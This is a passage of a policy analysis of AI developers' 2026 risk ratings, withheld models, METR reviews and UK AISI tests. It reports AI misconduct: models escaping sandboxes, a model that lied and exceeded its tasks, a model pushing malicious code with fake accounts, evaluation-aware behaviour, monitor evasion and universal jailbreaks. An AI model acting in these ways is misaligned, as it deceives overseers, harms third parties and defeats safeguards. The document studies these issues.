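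The timing of the change is a bigger problem. Mowshowitz argues that a company should need much stronger grounds for loosening a rule when a model is about to trigger it, and should sometimes accept the burden of a rule it now thinks is wrong. Anthropic could have said that the old threshold had plausibly been crossed, explained the consequences, and then proposed a better threshold. Amodei has defended the company's changes to its safety policy as necessary for flexibility.

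The rewording also obscures a change in the evidence. In February Anthropic judged that Opus 4.6 could not yet give well-resourced teams uplift towards a novel weapon. By August it thought its models might give them significant uplift, but it still rated the risk "low". The February rating could rely on the models being unable to help, while the August rating has to rely on other factors, such as how few capable teams want such a weapon, how hard the remaining work is, and how well the safeguards hold. In February the only safeguard Anthropic listed for this threat was to keep monitoring what its models could do.

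### System cards since August

Mythos 5.1 followed within weeks of the August report. Anthropic concluded that the model did not meet CB-2, mainly because experts and non-experts who tested it found its strategic judgement, ideas and technical advice inadequate.

METR contributed a preliminary assessment of the model's research abilities to the system card. METR (2026) based it mostly on material from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. It also ran a few of its own tests over ten working days. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could edit it, and METR approved the final text. The model received more scrutiny than most do before release, but the assessment was far from an independent audit.

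Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 on 9 November and again rated the risk from misalignment as low. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports tests in which Anthropic deliberately weakened the sandbox, the closed environment in which a model works. Mythos 5.2 used files or passwords from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5.

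This is a large improvement in the kind of behaviour that had made Anthropic less certain in August. Some of the improvement may not be real, because Mythos 5.2's output also expressed suspicion of being tested more often, and a model may behave better than usual when it treats a situation as a possible test.

### What "low" means

Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.2 received the same rating, although one broke out of its sandbox more than twelve times as often as the other. The scale is evidently coarse, and Anthropic attaches no probabilities to it, so readers have to interpret how likely a "low" risk is. In February, Anthropic described a catastrophe as something like an existential threat or the destabilisation of global systems, and said it treats sabotage as a priority if it could raise the likelihood of such an event by half or more.

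For a decision about withdrawal the number can be decisive. In the earlier invented example, withdrawing a model cost its users $600 million a year, and society was willing to pay $10 million to prevent a death. Withdrawal was therefore worthwhile if it saved more than 60 lives a year on average. If a catastrophe would kill 100 million people, it only has to lower the yearly chance of one by

60 / 100,000,000 = 0.0000006,

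or about 1 in 1.7 million. The two risks in the misalignment example, 1 in 25,000 and 1 in 4,600, are far above that, yet many people would call either of them low. A "low" rating therefore does not settle the matter in favour of keeping a model. What usually saves the model in this calculation is that withdrawal would remove only a small part of the risk, because staff would go on using it or attackers would turn to another.

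Developers could rate risks with numerical ranges instead of words. A single number would be falsely precise, because nobody can measure the chance that a model hides its goals, but a range would do no harm. If Anthropic estimated a risk at between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million a year, readers could dispute the estimate, compare it with other companies' estimates, and see whether it had changed between reports.

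In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who has worked on METR's investigations, complains more broadly that AI companies' claims about losing control of AI are too imprecise for anyone to "verify" or "disprove". Cotra wants companies and outside investigators to produce much more concrete evidence before anyone tries to certify conclusions. More evidence would help, but a clearer scale would take little work, and Anthropic could adopt it in its next report.

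### OpenAI's safety cases and the other developers

OpenAI judges its models one at a time and has no equivalent of Anthropic's ratings. In August 2026, after an unreleased model reached external systems during hacking tests, OpenAI began rewriting its rules, which it admitted were out of date, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). In November, its *Managing frontier AI risk* introduced safety cases and two reviews of each model, one before it moves from research to employee use and one before public release.

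This also extends OpenAI's scrutiny of models used inside the company. Under the *Frontier Governance Framework*, an earlier document written partly for California's and the EU's laws, OpenAI's formal risk assessments covered internally used models only in some cases, for the risk that a model could get around human oversight.

A safety case is in principle better suited to decisions about withdrawal than a periodic rating, because it sets out what has to be true for a particular step with a particular model to be acceptable. If the argument depends on a classifier and someone defeats the classifier, the company knows which permission is in doubt. Anthropic's reports cover the models together and include issues that no single safety case would, such as a gap in the classifiers across a class of users, so a company could usefully write both.

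Google DeepMind also requires safety cases for models that reach its thresholds. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* is the nearest thing to a common rating for several companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in this pilot assessment of the risk that AI agents inside the companies might begin to operate outside their developers' control. The pilot looked at that one threat over one month. xAI did not take part. According to Mowshowitz, Elon Musk had said some months earlier that xAI had no safety department because everyone there was responsible for safety.

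A withdrawal rule based on published ratings would thus apply mostly to Anthropic, and would discourage other developers from publishing any.

### What outside reviewers concluded

Reviewers of Anthropic's ratings have mostly agreed with the conclusion but criticized the argument for it. METR's first review covered the 2025 pilot report. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic rated Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 and argued that the rating would also hold for future models within a specified scope. METR agreed with the level of risk but doubted some of the evidence and reasoning. Anthropic published the review alongside its own report.

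In March 2026 METR reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 and agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. It mainly disagreed about how sensitive Anthropic's tests for misalignment were, since a model that recognises a test can behave well during it. METR also knew of some minor misbehaviour that the tests had missed, and suspected that there was more. It said it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. Such a record is fair evidence against frequent misbehaviour but poor evidence against rare misbehaviour, and no developer can have it before releasing a model. Anthropic revised its report in response, and METR reviewed the new version too.

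METR's May 2026 review of the automated-research section was much more critical. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of its own staff about how they used the model. METR found the sample too small and the answers too coarse, and noted that its earlier research had shown that such answers tend to be badly calibrated. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". And it had asked only whether AI could fully automate research, overlooking the possibility that AI might dangerously accelerate research well before then.

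METR would probably have rejected the rating of "very low" on the evidence in the report alone. It accepted the rating because of evidence that had emerged since the model's release, including its own tests and the absence of any public report of Claude automating a whole field. The rating was therefore probably right, but Anthropic had not shown this when it published the report. Anthropic planned changes in response, but METR found them insufficient and repeated its verdict in the updated version of its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*.

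Outside reviewers of the public evidence on Mythos 5.1 and weapons agreed that the model probably does not cross CB-2, but they thought the finding depended too much on a few people. Fewer than ten experts may have taken part in the main exercises, and only three commented on chemical weapons. In one automated test, on designing RNA sequences, humans had two to three hours, while the model had two hours of computer time and a million tokens (units of text), worth about $50. The reviewers estimated that the humans had two to ten times the model's resources, so the test may have understated what the model can do.

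They were most concerned that Anthropic had not asked any outsider to check the biological finding before release, although it had given outsiders a near-final version of the model to test for other dangers. Anthropic does not appear to have replied publicly. The criticism seems justified. An expert panel of this size might be enough for a model far below a threshold, but Anthropic had just raised the threshold and conceded that its models might give significant uplift.

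METR published its most important review for the question of withdrawal on 20 October 2026. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk in August was low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

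This agreement is much less reassuring than it sounds. If limited capability is what keeps the risk low, the rating stops being valid as models improve, and Anthropic has released stronger ones since. This could happen without any visible safeguard failure to warn of it. Limited capability is still a reason against withdrawing the models of July 2026, since a model that can't cause a catastrophe doesn't need to be withdrawn to prevent one, but it is a poor reason for confidence in the next model.

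Anthropic redacted nothing in that review, and METR made only minor changes at its suggestion. But Anthropic had the right to veto publication, and Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal version of the report. On 15 October Anthropic had announced better terms for future work. According to *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026), six METR staff would get nearly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and the company would have no veto over their risk analysis.

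In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) had argued in September that an arrangement of this kind could not work. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges compares this with the rules for accountants, who could not audit people they had lived with or dated, and adds that METR is too small and that Anthropic can end the arrangement at any time. METR's reviews of May and October partly answer the concern about its independence, since a captured reviewer would be unlikely to have written them. METR's lack of authority is a more serious problem, because it can tell the public that an argument is weak but can't make Anthropic restrict or withdraw a model.

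METR first published results from this deeper kind of access on 5 November, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from July's models had been low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. Anthropic had said in its August report that they had not. In its stock market filing on 10 November, the company said it had met the threshold.

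Readers can't easily judge who was right about July. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the ground that it could help other developers move faster. That worry is legitimate, since faster rivals are part of the danger. But METR also says that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations, which makes a second opinion especially useful.

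## Models held back or limited to selected users

In April 2026 Anthropic rated the catastrophic risks from Claude Mythos Preview as low but decided not to release the model to the public. Anthropic added in a footnote to the system card that its Responsible Scaling Policy had not required the decision.

Anthropic limited access to Mythos Preview mainly because the model could find unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers and exploit them without human help. Defenders can also use that ability, so Anthropic offered the model to organisations that maintain important software, for cybersecurity work only. This programme, Project Glasswing, gave them a chance to repair flaws before attackers had a comparable tool.

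Biology played little part in the decision to restrict access to Mythos Preview. Anthropic believed, with substantial uncertainty, that the risk from novel weapons would stay low even if everyone could use the model. It also considered the model the best-aligned it had trained, but warned that the model's rare lapses could be very concerning given its hacking ability. For the first time, Anthropic held a 24-hour alignment review before letting staff use an early version widely. That internal use began on 24 February, six weeks before the company published the system card.

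### One model in two versions

On 9 June, nine weeks after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic released a stronger model in two versions. Anyone could use Claude Fable 5, while Claude Mythos 5 went only to vetted partners, starting with those in Project Glasswing. The two have the same weights, but Fable 5 has extra classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry.

When one of these classifiers detects a high-risk request in Anthropic's apps, the request goes to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model, and the user sees a notice naming the model that answered. API requests don't fall back to another model by default. In tests of skills such as writing exploits, Mythos 5 scored far higher than Opus 4.8 and modestly higher than Mythos Preview. Fable 5 scored about the same as Opus 4.8 because the classifiers kept sending its work to Opus 4.8.

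Some invented numbers show what this achieves. Suppose Opus 4.8 gives an attacker 40% of the help that Mythos 5 would, and the classifiers miss 2% of dangerous requests. On average, Fable 5 then gives

0.98 × 40% + 0.02 × 100% = 41.2%

of the full help. Withdrawing Fable 5 would remove only the last 1.2 points, because the attacker could still use Opus 4.8. In the fields the classifiers cover, the design therefore does most of what withdrawal would do, while other users keep the better model. If someone finds a universal jailbreak, though, Fable 5 gives the full 100%, and withdrawing it would remove 60 points.

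The dangerous ability is still in the weights, so a thief who copied Fable 5's weights would also have Mythos 5. Anthropic concluded from its own and outside testing that breaking the cybersecurity safeguards was "extremely difficult (though not impossible)". The safeguards also blocked some harmless work. Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher who had joined Anthropic the month before, called them "a little too trigger-happy for launch".

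Biological risk was a greater concern for this release than it had been in April. Anthropic thought that without safeguards the new model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. It judged that the model had not crossed the CB-2 threshold, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models.

In July 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) announced 3.5 Flash Cyber, a specialised security model built on its Flash line, and limited it to governments and trusted partners. It is better than the ordinary Flash models at finding and patching flaws. Restricting a separate model is safer than putting a classifier in front of the full ability, because a jailbreak of an ordinary model can't release skills that only the specialised one has. This approach probably works less well for the strongest general models, whose hacking skill seems to come largely from being good at programming.

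### GPT-5.6

OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 models to vetted partners in June 2026 and delayed their full public launch at the US government's request, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that this "isn't quite the process that we think is optimal".

OpenAI's own findings had not shown a need for a delay. OpenAI treated the three GPT-5.6 models as High in both cybersecurity and biology, and it had been releasing models rated High in biology since ChatGPT agent. In its cybersecurity tests, the two stronger models, Sol and Terra, could find flaws and produce pieces of exploits but couldn't carry out a complete attack on a hardened target by themselves.

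The Trump administration said it was concerned that military or intelligence agencies in countries such as China and Russia might misuse advanced models in general, whereas the developers' thresholds for biological weapons start with novices. OpenAI did not acknowledge that the request had any legal force, but it had good reason to comply because two weeks earlier the government had used export controls against Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic had taken both offline.

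Some caution about GPT-5.6 was reasonable. Fortune (2026) reported that Sol was involved when OpenAI's models, working from a testing environment, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A second, unreleased model also played a key role, and OpenAI deactivated it. The limits on GPT-5.6 did not keep stronger models from the public for long, as OpenAI broadly released Sol's successor, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September.

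### Model 2

Anthropic did not cite danger as its reason for withholding Model 2. It told Axios that it routinely trains many exploratory versions that it doesn't intend to release, and that Model 2 is one of them. In its August risk report, Anthropic described a "noticeable improvement" on many internal tasks, though a smaller jump than the one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos. The decision not to release Model 2 is therefore poor evidence that Anthropic considered it too dangerous for the public.

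Holding a model back may change little inside a company. Anthropic's staff, for example, used Model 2 heavily for coding, for longer tasks that it carried out by itself, and for generating data. An analyst quoted by Axios warned that if other developers slowed down and Anthropic did not pause internally, Anthropic would most likely be the first to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. Anthropic has since released newer models, including Mythos 5.2.

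### GPT-6.1 Astra

Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that on 7 August OpenAI was still unsure whether GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level for hacking. That day, the company said it was expanding its safety tests and pausing internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements. OpenAI released the model less than four weeks later.

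OpenAI reserved the most advanced hacking functions for selected testers and added other safeguards for the release. According to its *Safety overview* (2026), the company trained Astra to resist jailbreaks over longer tasks and to refuse more requests from users it had flagged as potentially high risk. It also began monitoring for misaligned behaviour whenever the public model uses tools.

OpenAI treated its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, more severely. Gangwar (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that in late September OpenAI cancelled the launch planned for October. In internal tests, the model had failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and taken actions beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI had expected it to work much better without human help than GPT-6 Astra. That makes the faults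 worse, because a user who isn't watching can't stop the model and has to rely on its report of what it did.

Limiting this model to vetted users would not have solved the problem. Vetting keeps out people with bad intentions, but the model could still access accounts without permission when a legitimate user, such as a hospital or bank, deployed it.

Academics quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* mostly welcomed the decision. Andrea Baronchelli, who studies complex systems at City St George's, University of London, compared releasing such a model to selling a car whose brakes sometimes fail. Baronchelli added that the information OpenAI had released did not show how likely the model was to cause harm. Fazl Barez of Oxford wanted independent oversight of such decisions, and warned that training a model to do better on the tests it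 had failed might not fix the underlying fault.

That warning applies to the successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI released it on 17 November, seven weeks after news of the cancellation, to paying, business and university users of ChatGPT Work and its coding tool Codex, and to developers through the API (Rojas, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*). OpenAI described the safeguards as its strongest yet. It had found that the model was less resistant to jailbreaks, and it changed which high-risk requests the model refuses.

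In OpenAI's tests, GPT-6.2 Astra behaved about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most measures of alignment, but it was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, doubts that even the similar scores are reassuring, because models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them. The published comparison is with GPT-6 Astra, so it doesn't show how far OpenAI corrected the faults of the cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. Honest reporting was one of the concerns about that model, so it is worrying that GPT-6.2 Astra did worse on it than GPT-6 Astra.

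### Gemini 4 Argon

Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September and said it would withhold the model from the public for now, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). A small group of testers working on cyber defence had access first. Schenck (2026) reported in *Google pulls back the curtain to tease Gemini 4 Argon* that Google planned to extend access to AI Ultra subscribers once it was convinced the model was robust enough. Google gave no date for a general launch.

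The reasoning resembled Anthropic's in April. Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* offers early access to governments, healthcare providers, telecommunications companies and other important defenders so they can improve their security before new threats arrive. But the model opened to developers, businesses, scientists and consumers on 13 October, only 13 days after the announcement (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Argon*).

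Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers safeguards that run while the model answers, monitoring and account enforcement after launch, and tests of jailbreak resistance in cybersecurity, chemistry and biology. Thirteen days may be long enough to find some serious flaws and repair the worst of them, but many organisations take longer to install a patch. The episode resembles a staged launch more than a judgement that the model was too dangerous for general use.

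### Hacking, biology and behaviour

| Model | Main reason for the limit | Who had access outside the company | Later public release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Hacking ability | Partners in cyber defence | Fable 5, a successor, on 9 June |
| GPT-5.6 | Request from the US government | Vetted partners | GPT-6 Astra, a successor, on 3 September |
| Model 2 | Exploratory version, no danger given as the reason | Nobody announced | None planned as of August |
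| GPT-6.1 Astra | The model's own behaviour | Nobody announced | GPT-6.2 Astra, a successor, on 17 November |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Hacking ability | Testers working on cyber defence | The same model on 13 October |

Hacking was the deciding concern in two of the five cases and may have been in a third, GPT-5.6, although the government's stated concern there was broader. In another case, the deciding concern was the model's behaviour. Biological risk, the subject of the best-known findings of 2025, was not the deciding concern in any of the five.

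Giving defenders early access to a model helps more against hacking than against biological threats. Once a defender has patched a software flaw, a stronger model can't exploit it on that machine, so a few weeks' head start can permanently reduce the danger. Early access to a model that understands viruses reduces the danger much less, because vaccines and better hospitals take years. Developers also had working biology classifiers by 2026 and could apply them to each new model. Separating attack from defence is harder in hacking, because both begin with finding the flaw.

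The formal thresholds had little influence on who got access. Anthropic held back Mythos Preview although its policy did not require it to, and OpenAI limited access to GPT-5.6 although it had judged its safeguards sufficient. OpenAI put GPT-6 Astra on general release even though the model had reached the highest level in the company's framework. A law banning the public release of any model that reached the top level of its developer's own scale would have stopped GPT-6 Astra but not Mythos Preview.

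### Models already in service

None of these developers publicly applied the same reasoning to a model it was already offering. This is consistent in the hacking cases. Mythos Preview was far more capable than Anthropic's public models, so the reason for holding it back did not apply to them. A company also cannot give defenders a head start with a model that attackers have been using for months.

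The reason for cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra is different, because a model that exceeds its instructions does the same harm whether it is new or a year old. GPT-6 Astra also showed such behaviour, though it received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks. When testers told it to commit sabotage, it could sometimes evade OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI evidently considered this acceptable and the behaviour of GPT-6.1 Astra unacceptable. That judgement may well be right, but outsiders can't check it without comparable results for the cancelled model.

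Baronchelli's comparison with cars can be extended to deployed models, since carmakers also recall cars they have already sold when the brakes prove faulty. If OpenAI found that a deployed model was as unreliable as GPT-6.1 Astra, the same standard would at least require it to stop the model from acting in users' accounts and files without approval. Withdrawal would be justified if such limits didn't work. Users would lose more from a withdrawal than they did from the cancellation, but they would also be the most exposed to the model's mistakes.

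### Commercial motives

Critics suspect that developers hold models back partly to impress customers or hinder rivals. The suspicion grew when Anthropic released Fable 5 just over a week after confidentially filing to go public. According to Goldman, Anthropic disclosed in the system card that the model would secretly give weaker answers to people doing advanced AI development, such as building systems to train large models. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, wrote that the policy greatly strengthened the argument that "AI safety has been hype to justify monopolistic behavior by labs". Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic was using its best model for its own AI research while planning to sabotage others who tried to do the same.

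Anthropic apologised by the next day, saying it had "made the wrong tradeoff", and made the limits visible. It kept the restriction and now sends such requests to an Opus model. It argues that helping other developers build equally dangerous systems, possibly without equal safeguards, adds to the total risk. This is a real concern, but it also closely matches Anthropic's commercial interests. Its terms of service already banned using Claude to develop competing models, and in one system card heading it calls these limits "competitive use safeguards".

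Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield complained after the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra that "the more AI companies talk about slowing down, the less change we see". The dates partly support this, because GPT-6.2 Astra was publicly available seven weeks later.

The main reply is that holding a model back costs money, because the company can't sell it to the general public and rivals can use the time to catch up. OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares during the summer of 2026 (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026), so delays were particularly awkward. But investors may take "too dangerous to release" as a sign of a very good product, and a delay of a few weeks is an inexpensive way to advertise.

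Motives are hard to establish, but outsiders can ask whether a restriction fits the danger the company describes. Anthropic's restriction of Mythos Preview fits well, because software maintainers can confirm that a reported flaw is real, and access went to people who could repair it. The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra is harder to check, but few companies would report that a model lied to its developers in order to advertise it. The hidden limits in Fable 5 fit the stated danger least well, since warning users openly would have protected the public just as much.

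## What government testing institutes found

Outsiders could not check why OpenAI had cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, and they must rely on the developer's account for most test results. Two government bodies sometimes get more access. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is a research organisation inside the British technology ministry, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the Department of Commerce. Both measure what models can do and how well their safeguards work, but they don't certify models as safe or unsafe.

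The US AI Safety Institute, now called CAISI, and its UK counterpart first tested models together in late 2024. They evaluated an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and then OpenAI's o1 on biology, hacking and software development. They called their findings "preliminary" because they had limited time and resources.

UK AISI's later work comes with similar warnings. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) is the first public overview of its results. The UK government's press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, describes the report as "not intended to make policy recommendations". The report also leaves out the names of models and companies, so a reader who learns that a certain model has weak safeguards can't tell which model to avoid.

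The institute accesses models through an API, sometimes before their public release and sometimes with different safeguards from those on the public version. It warns that it may underestimate what models can do, because it often cannot retrain them and doesn't always build the best supporting software. In one case, two weeks of work on a leading model's supporting software raised the model's hacking score by nearly ten percentage points.

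### Scores against experts

The *Trends Report* draws on two years of tests on more than 30 systems. The rough scores in the last column come from applying the institute's published ratios to the experts' scores.

| Test | Human baseline | Best models by late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended biology questions | People with doctorates or similar experience, who scored 38% | Up to 60% better, or roughly 61% |
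| Open-ended chemistry questions | The same kind of experts, who scored 48% | Improving quickly, but behind biology relative to the experts |
| Fixing biology experiments that have gone wrong | Experts, who scored 44% | Almost 90% better, or a little over 80% |
| Fixing experiments from photographs | Experts, who scored 42%, 48% and 64% on three tasks | Better than the experts for the first time in mid-2025 |
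| Apprentice-level hacking tasks | No human score; the tasks call for one to three years' experience | 50%, up from under 9% in late 2023 |
| Expert-level hacking tasks | No human score; the tasks call for ten years' experience or more | First successes in 2025 |

The biology and chemistry baselines come from people who took the same test as the models, while the hacking baselines are experts' estimates of how much experience and time a person would need for each task. Based on those time estimates, the length of hacking task that a model could complete in half of its attempts doubled about every eight months, from under ten minutes in early 2023 to over an hour in mid-2025.

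Scores like these don't show how much a novice gains, but UK AISI has some evidence on that. People without a scientific background who used frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable plan for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). This result agrees with the other paper-based trials.

The institute also reports that, in its unpublished laboratory studies, novices with a model can succeed at hard tasks, and those who used the model more succeeded more often. This correlation may arise only because persistent people both ask more questions and finish more work. Hong and colleagues, who ran the largest laboratory trial, found no significant link between the amount of model use and success in cell culture.

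Models could find the DNA sequences for a plasmid, a small ring of DNA used in genetic engineering, but still struggled to put the pieces in the right order. On simplified tests of whether a model could copy itself to other computers, the best score rose from under 5% to over 60% in about two years, though models still had trouble with the last steps. These results make it more believable when a developer says it cannot rule out serious uplift, but they don't establish that uplift.

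### Every system's safeguards gave way

UK AISI has found a universal jailbreak for every system whose safeguards it tested. The answers it extracted were almost as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards.

The effort needed to get past safeguards has risen sharply for some models. The institute attacked the biological safeguards of two leading systems released six months apart. An expert got past the first system's safeguards in 10 minutes using a publicly known weakness, while the second system's took more than seven hours and a new method, about 40 times the effort. The institute expects a novice would need far longer.

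That comparison covers only two systems, and only in biology, the field that developers defend best. Basic, widely known jailbreaks worked on other recent models, and testers often found safeguards outside biology much easier to get past. More capable models weren't reliably harder to break. In data from a public attack contest, a model's general ability explained only about 10% of the variation in how well it resisted attacks. The institute attributes most of the difference to how much work the company had done on safeguards.

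If one universal jailbreak were enough to justify withdrawal, every system that UK AISI attacked would have to go, including the one that held out for seven hours. What matters more is who can find the jailbreak and whether it spreads. Suppose ten novices and two trained teams try to get dangerous help from a model. The safeguards let through 2% of what the novices ask for and 90% of what the teams ask for. The average leak is

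(10 × 0.02 + 2 × 0.9) / 12 ≈ 17%,

and nine-tenths of the leaked help goes to the two teams, who probably needed it least. If one of the teams publishes its method, the novices' leak also rises to 90%, and the total amount of leaked help grows more than fivefold. A single figure for how leaky the safeguards are hides this difference. Seven hours of expert work is a real obstacle to a novice, but only while nobody shares the result.

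### Hacking tests in 2026

In April 2026 UK AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had limited to partners in cyber defence. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports a significant improvement on simulated attacks with many steps. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model* reports that a newer version later became the first model to break into Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

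Some people thought Mythos Preview was no better than OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* attributes part of the disagreement to confusion between two versions. An early internal version was very close to GPT-5.5, while the version partners received in April was much stronger. A finding applies to the version tested, so an institute's pre-release finding may not hold for the released model if the developer keeps changing it.

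The simulations are easier than most real targets. The institute's best-known one, The Last Ones, is a 32-step attack on a corporate network of about 20 computers that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The network has no defenders, and there is no penalty for setting off an alarm. By the summer of 2026, four publicly released closed models had completed the simulation, the best of them in seven of ten attempts. Success shows that a model can attack a small, weakly defended network once someone has given it a way in.

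### When a model's reasoning suggests it is being tested

For its 2025 overview, UK AISI searched more than 2,700 records of its own tests for signs that models were underperforming on purpose. It found no reasoning that showed this, though in a few cases a model's reasoning identified the situation as a test and the model's behaviour changed.

A year later such reasoning was common. In 96% of runs in a pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2's reasoning mentioned that the model might be under evaluation, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), a Chinese news report on findings that UK AISI published on 2 December. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it.

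The 96% counts runs in which the possibility of a test came up, whether or not it changed the model's behaviour. Anthropic's own audits of Mythos 5.2 produced a more telling number. Researchers examined the model's internal activity as well as its words, and in 43% of the transcripts they linked awareness of a test to a definite choice the model made. But cheema (2026) complains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic gives little idea of whether this made the behaviour better or worse, or by how much.

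One small experiment suggests that the effect can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put Claude Fable 5.2, the general-release counterpart of Mythos 5.2, in a situation that tempted it to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of runs. When peralice added one line stating that the environment measured agents' behaviour, it cheated in 7%. The same line barely changed Fable 5.1's cheating rate, which fell from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative because it took a couple of days and covers one artificial situation.

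Some invented numbers show what an effect of that size would do to a test. Suppose testers see a forbidden action in 3% of runs, that the model treats 96% of the runs as tests, and that in those runs it misbehaves a fifth as often as it would in real use. The real rate is then

3% / (0.04 + 0.96 × 0.2) ≈ 13%.

If awareness of the test makes no difference, the real rate is 3%. If awareness suppresses the behaviour completely, the real rate is 3% / 0.04, or 75%. The test can't distinguish these cases, so the 3% figure gives little reassurance until someone measures how the model behaves when nothing suggests a test.

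A bad test result remains useful as evidence for much longer than a good one. UK AISI (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the institute's instructions in some July 2026 runs. In the worst of these, the model submitted malicious code to a software project outside the test and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, which was its normal practice at the time, and Anthropic notes that the safeguards on its general-release models were switched off. No real-world harm followed.

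Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were part of a simulation. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reran the scenario and found that the model's justifications for this belief were invalid. They also found that it frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models showed similar results. The researchers advise testers to count bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model reasons that the situation is simulated. This seems right, since a model that wrongly treats real people as simulated could make the same mistake in a customer's systems.

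Tests of ability are less affected than tests of behaviour when a model identifies that it is being tested. Identifying a test doesn't enable a model to solve a problem that is beyond it, so a high score is still evidence of ability, provided the model didn't cheat. UK AISI reports one case of cheating, in which a model given a hacking task that AISI had accidentally made impossible ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's testing systems. A low score is harder to trust, because a model could in principle underperform deliberately.

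### Monitoring in service

If tests before release are less useful, developers have to rely more on monitoring models in use. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) concludes that several of the properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening. The technical paper behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute had expected.

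One of these properties is that models have needed to write out their reasoning to do anything difficult, so a monitor could read it. 凤凰网 reports that GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out any working. The previous best was problems that would take such a student about six minutes.

In another experiment, UK AISI told models to break out of a simulated sandbox while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Mythos 5.2 escaped without raising an alarm in 45% of its attempts, compared with under 15% for earlier models. However, it refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs (0.36 × 0.45). UK AISI also tested a pre-release version of the model with its safeguards off. The monitor caught almost all the escapes that needed the most complicated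 actions.

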